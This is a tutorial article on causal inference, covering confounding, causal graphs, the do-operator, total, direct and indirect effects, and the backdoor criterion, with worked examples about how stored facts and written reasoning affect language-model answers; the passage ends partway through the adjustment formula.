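# Deconfounding: isolating the direct causal effect of an input on an output

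## What confounding is and how a causal graph shows it

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and deconfounding removes the part of their statistical association that comes from it. If this succeeds, the remaining association is causal and reflects how changing one variable (the input) affects the other (the output). Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists face confounding whenever they draw causal conclusions from records instead of experiments, and people who study language models face it when they ask what produced a model's answer. Removing confounding does not by itself isolate the input's direct effect, because the remaining association also includes any effect the input has through intermediate variables.

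In a textbook case of confounding, monthly burglaries rise and fall with ice-cream sales in a place with cold winters. Neither causes the other. Outdoor temperature raises both in summer and lowers both in winter. The correlation is real, so police could use ice-cream sales to forecast which months will have more burglaries, but banning ice cream would not reduce burglaries.

Identifying confounders requires causal assumptions as well as data, so a computer cannot find them just by searching a dataset for variables that correlate with both the input and the output. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009), a computer scientist who built much of the graphical theory described below, rejects every definition of a confounder based on correlations alone. His counterexample is a variable that lies on the causal path from the input to the output. For example, suppose a drug prevents strokes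 by lowering blood pressure. Blood pressure correlates with both taking the drug and having a stroke, but it is the means by which the drug works, so a researcher who corrected for it would remove the drug's benefit from the estimate. Pearl's general principle is that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational data cannot test. A causal graph is a way to write down such assumptions.

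### Graphs and the equations behind them

In a causal graph each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent, the one at the head is its child, and everything downstream of a variable is its descendant. The arrows may not form a loop, so no variable can be its own cause. The graph for the burglary case has three nodes and two arrows:

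ice-cream sales ← temperature → burglaries

The strongest claim in this graph is that ice-cream sales and burglaries have no direct effect on each other, shown by the missing arrow between them. The arrow from temperature to burglaries is a weaker claim because it allows the effect to be of any size, even tiny. Researchers have to use their knowledge of the subject to justify leaving an arrow out. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (Bulbulia, 2024), a tutorial for the human sciences, advises researchers who disagree about the right graph to publish several and run a separate analysis for each.

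Behind the graph stands a structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define by four ingredients: background variables that the model leaves unexplained, the variables that it does explain, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. With T for temperature, S for ice-cream sales and B for burglaries, the functions are

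T = f(U₁)
S = g(T, U₂)
B = h(T, U₃)

where U₂ might cover the price of ice cream and the date of a local festival, and U₃ the number of police on patrol. Here the U terms are independent of one another. If the festival also emptied people's houses, U₂ and U₃ would share a cause, and the graph would need another confounder.

The equals sign in these equations works in one direction only. Suppose that the severity of a symptom, y, depends on the severity of a disease, x, as y = βx + u. Algebra permits the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, which could be misread as meaning that the symptom influences the disease. Pearl recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright, who faced this problem in the 1920s, drew arrows beside his equations to fix the direction. A structural equation also stays the same when somebody changes one of the other equations, which ordinary algebra does not guarantee. For example,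 heat would still affect burglaries in the same way if the council banned ice cream.

### Chains, forks and colliders

A path in a causal graph is any route between variables that follows the arrows in either direction. It can contain only three kinds of junction, and these determine whether the variables at its ends are associated in the data.

In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are associated through B. If temperature affects an ice-cream vendor's income only through sales, then income tends to be higher in hot months, but among months with identical sales, temperature gives no further information about income. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has the same value, as with sales here.

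The burglary example is a fork, A ← B → C. The two outer variables are associated because they have a common cause, and conditioning on that cause removes the association. Among months with the same temperature, ice-cream sales no longer help predict burglaries.

Colliders behave the opposite way. In A → B ← C, A and C start out independent, and conditioning on B makes them dependent. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If a truthful witness reports that at least one coin landed tails, the chance that the first coin is tails rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second coin then turns out to be heads, the first must be tails; if the second is tails, the chance for the first drops back to 1/2. Neither coin affected the other, so the dependence comes entirely from selecting on a consequence they share. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider can have the same effect. Researchers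 can introduce this kind of selection unintentionally, for instance by keeping only the cases that turned out well.

These rules combine into a test for a whole path. Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is outside the set and has no descendant in it. Otherwise the path is open. If the set blocks every path between two variables, Pearl calls them d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent given the set. Data can contradict a graph mainly by showing that two such variables are dependent. If ice-cream sales still predicted burglaries among equally warm months, and the sample were large enough to rule out chance, the graph would be missing an arrow or a common cause.

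A backdoor path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow into X, such as ice-cream sales ← temperature → burglaries. Causal paths begin with an arrow out of X. Confounding is present when a backdoor path is open, because the association along that path mixes with whatever X does to Y. Conditioning on any of W, Z or V blocks the path X ← W ← Z → V → Y, so a researcher who cannot measure the common cause Z may still be able to block the path by conditioning on W or V. A backdoor path that contains a collider is already closed, but conditioning on the collider can open it. Adding more control variables can therefore introduce bias.

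### Seeing and doing

The police force that forecasts burglaries from ice-cream sales needs P(B | S = s), the distribution of burglaries in months when sales happened to be s. The council that bans ice cream needs P(B | do(S = s)), the distribution that would result if somebody set sales to s from outside. Pearl defines the do-operator as replacing the equation for S with S = s and leaving all the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this erases every arrow into S, including the one from temperature. No path then connects sales with burglaries, so P(B | do(S = s)) = P(B) for every s. The observed distribution P(B | S = s), however, shifts toward more burglaries when sales are high.

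The gap arises because we learn about a variable's causes when we observe it. A month of high sales was probably hot, and burglary is more common in hot months. If the council fixes the level of sales by order, we learn nothing about the weather from that level. There is no gap when no backdoor path is open. In Pearl's example, a chain Z → X → Y with independent background factors, the equation for Y contains only X and Y's own background term. That term is independent of X, so observing X = x leads to the same expected Y as setting X = x. Randomised experiments use the same fact. When a coin toss decides who receives a treatment, the toss is unrelated to the patients' existing health, so observing that a patient received the treatment leads to the same expected outcome as giving it to them.

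Bareinboim and colleagues arrange causal questions in three layers, called seeing, doing and imagining. Whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing, while whether an aspirin stopped yesterday's headache is a question about imagining, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the same person without it. Their main theorem is that, for almost all structural causal models, data from a lower layer do not determine the answers at higher layers. Collecting more observations does not solve this, so the missing information has to come from an experiment or from assumptions such as the arrows of a graph.

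Many statisticians express the same ideas through potential outcomes. Bulbulia writes Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but we can observe at most one of the two outcomes. The two notations are consistent, since P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y(x) equals y.

### An example from language models

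A language model is a program that continues the text a user supplies, called the prompt. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterward. They contain whatever the model has learned about the world. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the program computes from the prompt and the weights, so they differ with every prompt. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", the weights may contain that fact about the author, or they may contain only a general association between Swedish-sounding names and Sweden. Either could produce the same answer, so a right answer alone does not show that the model used knowledge of the fact.

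The Lindgren case comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which checked how often this happens in a dataset that interpretability researchers had used to study how models recall facts. The dataset contains 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, completes correctly. For 510 of them the model probably relied on a shortcut such as the form of a name, and in 365 the subject was so little known that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact. The paper uses popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, as a proxy for memorisation. This is a reasonable way to sort examples, but it cannot separate the effect of memorisation from that of popularity, because it measures one by the other.

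In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used a causal graph to study, for instance, whether a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together in its training text, regardless of the question. Retraining a model on altered text would answer this, but it would be very expensive. They instead wrote the question with the do-operator, used the graph to identify the confounders, and estimated the effect from existing data. They found that co-occurrence influenced the answers of the 32 models they examined, all of which are now old.

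The following example is invented, and its numbers are round for ease of calculation. A researcher puts many factual questions to a language model. Let X = 1 if the model has the fact stored and X = 0 if not, let Y = 1 if it answers correctly, and let Z = 1 if the subject of the question is popular and Z = 0 if it is obscure. Half of the questions concern popular subjects, so P(Z = 1) = 0.5. The remaining probabilities depend on popularity:

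| Subject | Chance that the fact is stored | Chance of a correct answer if stored | Chance of a correct answer if not stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (Z = 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Obscure (Z = 0) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The graph has three arrows: X → Y, Z → X and Z → Y. Popular subjects occur more often in training text, so the model is more likely to store facts about them. It is also more likely to guess those facts correctly, because the text around a famous name offers more to guess from. Popularity (Z) is therefore a common cause of storage (X) and correctness (Y), and X ← Z → Y is an open backdoor path. Comparing stored facts with facts that are not stored would mostly compare popular subjects with obscure ones. With these numbers, the model answers 57% of all questions correctly, and about a quarter of those correct answers concern facts it has not stored. In the other three quarters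 the fact is stored, but the model may have answered without using it.

Real models differ from this one in how strongly popularity affects storage. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could also usually answer each of four questions about it, two of them asked in reverse. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a far smaller gap than 0.8 against 0.2 in the model above. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Smaller models showed much larger gaps in storage. For a frontier model, then, the arrow from popularity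 to storage is weak, and popularity influences the answer mostly through how easily the model retrieves what it has stored.

The guessing rates in the table are also generous. In under 0.5% of cases, a model in that study passed all four questions, without reasoning, on a fact it had not stored. But Calderon and colleagues had picked facts that are hard to guess, and passing four questions is much harder than passing one.

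The effect of popularity also differs between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared 600 entities in three popularity bands, measuring popularity by the number of statements about each entity on Wikidata, a public database of facts. GPT-5.4 produced a larger share of the reference facts for the most popular band than for the least popular (0.472 against 0.34), but a smaller share of its statements were correct (0.622 against 0.69). DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures as popularity rose, and Llama 4 Scout barely changed. We therefore can't assume that an estimate of how strongly popularity confounds storage and correctness in one model holds for another.

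## Deciding which effect is wanted: total, direct or along one path

If the control variables satisfy the backdoor criterion, the standard graphical test for having removed confounding, adjusting for them gives the total effect of the input, which is everything that changing the input does to the output by whatever route. People often mistake this for the direct effect. The two are guaranteed to be equal only when there is no mediator, a variable that the input affects and that in turn affects the output, such as blood pressure in the stroke example.

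The total and direct effects can differ greatly. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which raise the risk of thrombosis. A trial that assigned the pill at random would have no confounding, but it would measure the sum of the harmful and protective effects, which could be near zero. Pearl (2013) borrows this example from Hesslow in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. He points out that the sum depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant anyway, whereas the pill's direct effect is a stable biological relationship that should carry over from one society to another.

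Robins and Greenland had already asked when data can separate direct from indirect effects, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Pearl's paper added formulas for effects along chosen paths, which hold whatever the shape of the relationships between the variables.

### One example, several effects

Suppose a researcher makes up many facts and trains a language model on a random half of them, and that training on a fact always stores it. The researcher then asks about all of them, and the model writes out some reasoning before each answer. Let X = 1 if the model has the fact stored, M = 1 if the written reasoning mentions the fact (which can also happen by a lucky guess), and Y = 1 if the answer is correct. Because the researcher chose the facts at random, X has no confounders. Suppose for now that M and Y have no common cause except X. The numbers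 are invented:

| | Chance that the reasoning mentions the fact | Chance of a correct answer if it does | Chance of a correct answer if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stored (X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Fact not stored (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

M(x) is what the reasoning would contain if somebody set storage to x, and Y(x, m) is what the answer would be if somebody set storage to x and the mention to m. Y(x) is short for Y(x, M(x)), the answer when the reasoning responds to storage as it normally does. E is the average over questions.

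The total effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. With the fact stored, the model answers correctly in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 of cases. Without it, the model answers correctly in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35 of cases, so the total effect of storing the fact is 0.49.

A controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one value for every question:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The direct effect is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10 if the reasoning always mentions the fact, and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.30 if it never does. It is smaller when the reasoning mentions the fact because the model can copy it from there and a stored version adds little, whereas otherwise the weights are the only source. Statisticians call this dependence on the reasoning an interaction between X and M. In a linear model without interactions, the direct effect would be the same at every value of the mediator, which is why people using older methods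 could speak of "the" direct effect.

The natural direct effect lets the mediator vary from question to question, but holds it at the value it would have had without the stored fact:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Without confounding, this is an average of the controlled effects, weighted by how often each value of M occurs when X = 0. Here it is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.28.

Pearl gives a medical example in which the controlled and natural direct effects differ. A patient takes aspirin only for headaches caused by a drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would not take aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect is not zero because the drug would work if a doctor made sure the patient took aspirin. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer that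 wants to eliminate the headaches, and with them the extra aspirin, needs the natural one.

In the language-model example, subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves 0.49 − 0.28 = 0.21, which is the effect that passes through the written reasoning, E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]. Storage raises the chance of a mention by 0.7, and a mention raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.3 when the fact is stored, which gives the same 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

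Many researchers call this quantity the natural indirect effect. Pearl uses that name for a slightly different quantity, E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))], in which the model lacks the fact but its reasoning mentions the fact as often as it would if the model had it. A mention raises accuracy more when the model lacks the fact (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5), so Pearl's indirect effect is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Adding the natural direct effect gives 0.63, which exceeds the total effect by 0.14 because the two routes are partly redundant, and some correct answers that either route alone would produce are counted twice. Pearl's theorem for the general case avoids this double counting by equating the total effect to the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from X = 1 to X = 0, which here is −0.21.

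*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) treats this dependence on the starting point as a defect. It argues that an indirect effect should measure what happens when the direct path is switched off, but the natural version only holds the input at a reference level, so the answer changes with that level. One way to handle this is to report the interaction separately. *Causal mediation analysis*, an introduction for practitioners, describes a split of the total effect into four parts. In the example, the total of 0.49 is made up of 0.30 from storage with no mention, 0.35 from mediation alone, −0.02 from interaction with the mentions that would have occurred anyway, and −0.14 from interaction with the mentions that storage brings about.

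Natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of a path-specific effect, which Pearl defines by choosing arrows in the graph. The change in the input passes along the chosen arrows. Along every other arrow, a variable receives the value its parent would have had without the change. Suppose that a model first writes a list of relevant facts, L, then an argument, M, and then an answer, Y:

L = f(X, U₁)
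M = g(X, L, U₂)
Y = h(L, M, U₃)

The effect of X along the single path X → L → M → Y is the average of

h(L(0), g(0, L(1), U₂), U₃) − Y(0)

The argument draws on the list the model would write with the fact stored, while the answer draws on the list it would write without the fact. The list, L, therefore has to take two values at once, and Pearl notes that data do not determine this effect even when the background terms are independent.

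### Matching the effect to the question

Disputes about discrimination usually concern a direct effect. Pearl quotes an American court whose central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, apply the same reasoning to doctors. A patient's income can legitimately affect a diagnosis by affecting the patient's health, so they define bias as the part of the effect that does not pass through health. They estimate a controlled direct effect rather than a natural one because it needs weaker assumptions and, in their view, measures bias in a decision equally well.

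The right choice is less obvious with language models. Here, an answer counts as knowledge-driven if it would change when the relevant stored knowledge changed and the cues in the prompt stayed the same. A cue is something like a user's stated opinion, which can change the answer without affecting whether it is true. A model that recalls a fact, writes it down and then uses it has answered from knowledge, so the effect through the reasoning counts and the total effect of 0.49 is the one to report. A researcher who held the reasoning fixed, assuming that a direct effect is always the purer measure, would leave out the 0.21 that passes through it.

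Somebody who reads the reasoning to supervise the model wants to know how far a stored fact can move the answer without appearing in the text. The controlled effect with no mention, 0.30, measures this.

### Confounders of the mediator and the output

Estimating a direct effect requires a second assumption, that no unadjusted variable affects both the mediator and the output. Randomising the input does not guarantee this.

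Suppose storing a fact has no effect on the model's answers. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly, regardless of what it has stored or written. Its reasoning mentions the fact whenever the fact is stored, and otherwise only when the question is easy. Among the answers whose reasoning mentions the fact, the questions about stored facts are half easy and half hard, so the model gets 65% of them right. The questions about unstored facts are all easy, so it gets 90% right. Holding the mediator fixed therefore gives an estimated direct effect of −0.25, although the true effect is zero.

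The mention is a collider here, on the path X → M ← difficulty → Y, so conditioning on it opens the path. The total effect does not have this problem. The model's accuracy without conditioning on the reasoning is 65% in both groups.

Robins and Greenland showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way of estimating a direct effect, can give a biased estimate. In *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) criticized epidemiologists for the same reason when they compare an effect estimate before and after adjusting for a mediator and read the difference as the indirect effect. One remedy is to measure difficulty and compare answers within each level of it; among easy questions, the spurious effect disappears. The other is to set the mediator M directly, here by writing the reasoning for the model,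 so that difficulty no longer affects M.

*Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, distinguishes four kinds of confounding. For a controlled direct effect, researchers have to account for confounders of the input and output, and of the mediator and output. Natural effects also require that nothing confounds the input and the mediator, and that the input does not affect any confounder of the mediator and output.

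That last condition often fails. Suppose that storing a fact about a person makes the model more likely to recognise the person's name, and that recognition affects both the reasoning and the answer. Ignoring recognition leaves the mediator and the output confounded, but holding it fixed removes the part of storage's effect that passes through recognition. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same problem in a medical dataset and concludes that natural effects generally cannot be identified there.

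### The cross-world assumption

Even without such a variable, estimating natural effects requires an assumption that ordinary experiments cannot test. Y(1, M(0)) is the answer a model would give if it had the fact but its reasoning were what it would have produced without the fact. For a patient, it is the outcome under treatment with the mediator at the level it would have had without treatment. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) explains that nobody can observe both parts for the same individual, because they come from conflicting interventions. To estimate the average, researchers assume that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) for every m. This is called the cross-world assumption because the two quantities belong to different hypothetical worlds.

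A structural causal model with independent background terms implies the assumption. But the same graph can also stand for a weaker model, which restricts the variables under each setting of the input separately and not how they relate across settings. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, construct a case in which every ordinary assumption holds but the cross-world assumption fails. The input is knee surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the output is quality of life. A hypothetical gene damages the joint, which slows walking in people who have not had surgery. In people who have had surgery, the gene cannot affect the artificial joint, but it worsens scarring, which lowers their quality of life. The gene does not confound walking speed and quality of life within either group, but it does link walking speed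 without surgery to quality of life with surgery, and that is enough to bias estimates of the natural effects.

They then simulated the case under 327,680 combinations of parameters. When quality of life was a yes-or-no outcome and the parameters were medically plausible, the usual formula's result differed from the true direct effect by at most 0.04, but this was almost 70% of the effect itself. With a continuous outcome, the error reached about three residual standard deviations.

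Researchers can also drop the assumption and work out the range of values that the data allow. In the stored-fact example, Andrews and Didelez's bounds put the natural direct effect between 0.15 and 0.35, rather than at exactly 0.28. The data show that a model with the fact stored would answer 60% of questions correctly without mentioning it, and that a model without the fact would leave it out of its reasoning on 90% of questions, but they don't show how far those two sets of questions overlap. The effect is largest if all of the 60% fall within the 90%, and smallest if the overlap is as small as possible.

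Critics object that a quantity of this kind has no place in an empirical science, since no intervention on patients produces it and no trial could show an estimate to be wrong. Robins and Greenland found that even a crossover trial, in which each patient spends time both on and off the treatment, does not separate direct from indirect effects unless the researchers make special assumptions. The main reply has been to change the target. An interventional effect replaces each individual's own M(0) with G(0), a random draw from the distribution of the mediator under X = 0:

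interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]
interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

In the stored-fact example these are again 0.28 and 0.21, but now an experiment could measure them. To estimate E[Y(1, G(0))], the researcher would take a model with the facts stored and insert a mention into the reasoning on a random 10% of questions. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* adds that interventional effects can still be estimated when the input affects a confounder of the mediator and output, which was one of the original reasons for proposing them.

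The interventional indirect effect is not always what people mean by an indirect effect. Suppose that on half of the questions, storing the fact makes the reasoning mention it, but the mention doesn't change the answer. On the other half, the reasoning never mentions the fact, but a mention would turn a wrong answer into a right one. No answer depends on storage through the reasoning, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But half of all questions have a mention when the fact is stored, so G(1) places mentions on half of the questions at random. A quarter of all questions then gain a correct answer, and the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. Andrews and Didelez also note that the interventional effects may not add up to the total effect.

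Redefining the effect does not remove confounding. *How Much Chronic Disease Out-of-Pocket Expenditure Runs Through Pain?*, which uses Korean panel data, estimates interventional effects because cross-world independence was not credible. It acknowledges that the survey did not measure disease severity, a likely confounder, and that the choice of effect does not adjust for it.

Researchers can restart a language model from the same state as often as they like, which doctors can't do with a patient. They can therefore take the reasoning that a version without the fact produced for a question and insert it into a version with the fact. The resulting answer is Y(1, M(0)) for that question, so they don't need a cross-world assumption. They must still assume that inserted reasoning affects a model's answer as its own reasoning would. They can test this in part by pasting a model's own reasoning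 back in and checking whether the answer stays the same.

### Two studies of language models

In *Beyond Surface Structure*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) used these definitions to ask whether models respond to a question's content (its deep structure) or its wording (its surface structure). They treated the effect of content as direct and the effect of wording as indirect. For each question that a model had answered correctly, they made two edits. One changed the content, for instance by hiding "50" in "What is 50 times 20?", and the other changed only the wording, by hiding "is". They estimated the indirect effect as the share of answers that changed after the wording edit, and the direct effect as the share that changed after the content edit, minus the indirect effect.

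They tested 12 models on five tasks in mathematics, logic and common sense. On two-digit multiplication, Llama-3-8b answered 71% of questions correctly. Editing the content changed nearly all of those answers, while editing only the wording changed 26.4%. The indirect effect is therefore 0.264, and the direct effect, which is the difference between the two rates, is 0.733. The direct effect was positive for most models and tended to rise with accuracy.

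Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 models to recognise toxic comments, using training sets in which toxicity coincided more and more often with mentions of a social identity. On test comments with the same pattern, accuracy stayed high while the estimated direct effect of content fell. The estimated direct effect can therefore detect a model that gets right answers from the wrong feature, which accuracy cannot do.

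But the quantity the paper estimates is a substitute. The true indirect effect would require a question with the wording of the content edit and the content of the original. No such question exists, because hiding the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" removes part of the original content. The paper uses a similar wording edit instead, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how similar the two edits are. Its direct effect also holds the wording at its value after the change, whereas the natural direct effect holds it at its value before. In the stored-fact example, the paper's version would be 0.14, half the natural direct effect, so figures from the two definitions are not comparable. The paper interprets a positive value as evidence of comprehension, but this evidence is weak, because a lookup table of memorised products would also stop answering 1,000 if one of the numbers were hidden.

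*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) avoids the problem of inseparable edits by using a mediator that can be changed on its own. The researchers asked models to write an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a step-by-step record of a program's variables, and then a final answer. In each task, a fixed rule determines which answer follows from the structure. The researchers edited the structure, left the original input unchanged, and asked for the answer again. This measures the effect of M on Y with X held fixed, which is the second half of the indirect path. If the answer does not follow the edit, the model must be producing its answer some other way or failing to apply the rule.

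Across 12 models and four benchmarks, answers often matched the structures that the models had written, but many no longer matched after the structure was edited. On three benchmarks, the share of cases in which the answer matched both before and after the edit was on average 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share in which it matched before the edit. The gap was smaller on the fourth.

The result depended heavily on whether the model had another way to reach the answer. In one task, models graded chemistry answers with a rubric, and the score is hard to reach without adding up the rubric's entries. Llama-3.1 70B matched its own rubric in 70% of cases and matched both the original and the edited rubric in 64%. In another task, models predicted the output of a short Python function after writing down the value of each variable at each step. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an output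 that matched its own record in 74% of cases but followed the edited record in only 17%. A model that is good at programming can work out the output from the function itself. Ignoring the edit is not necessarily a fault, since falsifying the record does not change what the function returns, but it does mean that the written steps did not determine the answer.

Some models may have tried to follow the edit but miscalculated. Somov and colleagues tested this by letting eight models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule, and the gap mostly fell below 3 points. They conclude that much of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation, but on the programming task they attribute it to models bypassing the record. The test cannot show which explanation is right, because the tool both does the calculation and stops the model from writing an answer straight from the input.

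All the models had open weights. The Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning mode off, so the percentages may not carry over to models that reason at length before answering. Stronger instructions to trust the edited structure gave mixed results. Training models to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better, though not everywhere. On a fact-checking task, this training raised the accuracy of Qwen-3 8B from 63% to 92% and its agreement with its own checklists from 72% to 93%. The share of cases in which it agreed with both the original and the edited checklist fell from 31% to 29%.

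## Conditioning on the confounder

The stored-fact example had no confounding because the researcher chose at random which facts to train the model on. Researchers usually study a model that somebody else has trained. In such a model, a subject's popularity affects both what the model has stored and what it can guess. If researchers can measure popularity, they can remove its influence by comparing answers within each level of popularity and averaging the comparisons. But they first have to decide which variables to hold fixed, and a bad choice can add bias.

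### Choosing the control variables

Pearl's backdoor criterion is a test for a proposed set of control variables. As Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, state it, a set passes for an input X and an output Y under two conditions:

- the set contains no descendant of X;
- the set blocks every backdoor path from X to Y.

Excluding descendants of X leaves its causal paths intact, while blocking the backdoor paths removes the confounding.

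To see how the test works, add three variables to the running example. As before, X is whether the model has the fact stored, Y is whether it answers correctly, and Z is the subject's popularity. Let M be whether the written reasoning mentions the fact, A how recently the subject became known, and B the subject's profession. The arrows are:

X → Y, X → M, M → Y
Z → X, Z → Y
A → X, A → Z
B → Z, B → Y

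A singer who became famous last year may be very popular, but the training text will contain little about her, so A affects both Z and X. Singers attract more readers than chemists do, and we can suppose that facts about singers are also easier for a model to guess, so B affects both Z and Y.

The researcher begins by ruling out M, because it is a descendant of X. The next step is to list every path that starts with an arrow into X and ends at Y:

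X ← Z → Y
X ← A → Z → Y
X ← Z ← B → Y
X ← A → Z ← B → Y

Popularity (Z) is a collider on the path X ← A → Z ← B → Y, so that path is closed as long as we don't condition on Z. The other three paths are open. The last step is to check each candidate adjustment set against all four paths.

| Variables held fixed | Passes? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Three backdoor paths are open |
| Z | No | X ← A → Z ← B → Y opens |
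| A and B | No | X ← Z → Y stays open |
| Z and A | Yes | All four paths are blocked |
| Z and B | Yes | All four paths are blocked |
| Z, A and M | No | M is a descendant of X |

Conditioning on popularity alone fails, even though popularity is a confounder. Among equally popular subjects, those who became known long ago don't owe their popularity to being new, so they are more often singers. The model has stored more about them because they have been known for longer, and answers about singers are also easier to guess. Storage would therefore predict correct answers within a level of popularity even if it had no effect on them. *Statistical methods in public health*, a set of slides from the University of Helsinki, contains a larger graph in which conditioning on one variable fails alone but works when combined with either of two others.

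Both {Z, A} and {Z, B} give unbiased estimates, but their precision differs. Cinelli and colleagues recommend adjusting for the variables closer to the output. Adjusting for profession removes some of the variation in correctness that would otherwise be noise, whereas adjusting for recency removes variation in storage that the researcher needs for the comparison. Free software can search for valid sets in graphs too large to check by hand, though the user has to supply the graph.

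### Three bad controls

Adding a control variable can make a regression estimate worse, though people who learn regression from standard textbooks may think that more controls are always better. Cinelli and colleagues work through 18 small graphs to show when an extra control does harm. They calculate the bias in each graph for a linear model with standardised variables, in which every arrow has a single coefficient.

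A mediator is a bad control when estimating a total effect. Suppose X affects M with a coefficient of 0.8, M affects Y with a coefficient of 0.5, and X has no other effect on Y. The total effect is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, but a regression that includes M gives X a coefficient of zero. Zero is the correct direct effect here, but it would be a mistake to report it as the total effect. Controlling for a consequence of the mediator removes only part of the total effect. A researcher might control for the length of the written reasoning without noticing that mentioning the fact makes the reasoning longer. If M affects length with a coefficient of 0.9, adjusting for length reduces the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.16.

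Conditioning on a collider, a common effect of two variables, causes a different kind of error. Suppose a model knows a fact with probability 1/2, the prompt independently contains a helpful cue with probability 1/2, and the model answers correctly if and only if it has at least one of the two. Among correct answers with the cue, the probability that the model knows the fact is 1/2, because the cue is sufficient for a correct answer. Among correct answers without the cue, the probability is 1, because the model could only have answered correctly by knowing the fact. A researcher who looked only at correct answers might conclude that cues suppress knowledge, although in the full data the probability of knowledge is 1/2 with or without the cue.

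The dataset that Saynova and colleagues examined has this problem because it contains only prompts that the model completed correctly. We should expect shortcuts and memorised facts to be negatively associated in this dataset, even if they were unrelated across all prompts.

Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known medical case. Infants of mothers who smoked had higher mortality than other infants, but among infants with low birth weight the relationship was reversed. Smoking can lower birth weight, and so can birth defects and malnutrition. If a low-weight infant's mother did not smoke, something else must have caused the low weight, and that cause may be more dangerous than smoking. Looking only at low-weight infants could therefore produce the reversal even if smoking protects no infant.

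The third bad control is harder to spot because it comes before the input, and econometrics textbooks usually treat such variables as safe. Suppose popularity had no effect of its own on storage or correctness, and delete Z → X and Z → Y from the six-variable graph. The only remaining backdoor path is X ← A → Z ← B → Y, which is closed. The unadjusted comparison is then unbiased, and adjusting for popularity biases it. Researchers call this M-bias because the path looks like the letter M when drawn with A and B at the top.

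In the linear version, adjusting for Z changes the estimate by

−abcd / (1 − a²b²)

where a and b are the coefficients of A on X and on Z, and c and d are those of B on Z and on Y. If all four are 0.5, the bias is −0.07. If all four are 0.7, it is −0.32. M-bias is therefore small unless all four links are strong, because the numerator multiplies them together.

A study of whether one person's civic engagement leads another person to become engaged can run into M-bias by looking only at friends. Each person's altruism affects their own engagement and whether the two become friends. Friendship is therefore a collider, and restricting the data to friends creates an association between the two people's engagement.

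If popularity affects correctness and the researcher has measured neither recency nor profession, the estimate is biased whether or not the researcher controls for popularity. The graph alone does not show which bias is larger, so the researcher needs some idea of how strong the effects are.

### The adjustment formula

Suppose Z now stands for a set of variables that passes the backdoor criterion. The rules of probability allow us to split P(y | do(x)) by the level of Z:

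P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

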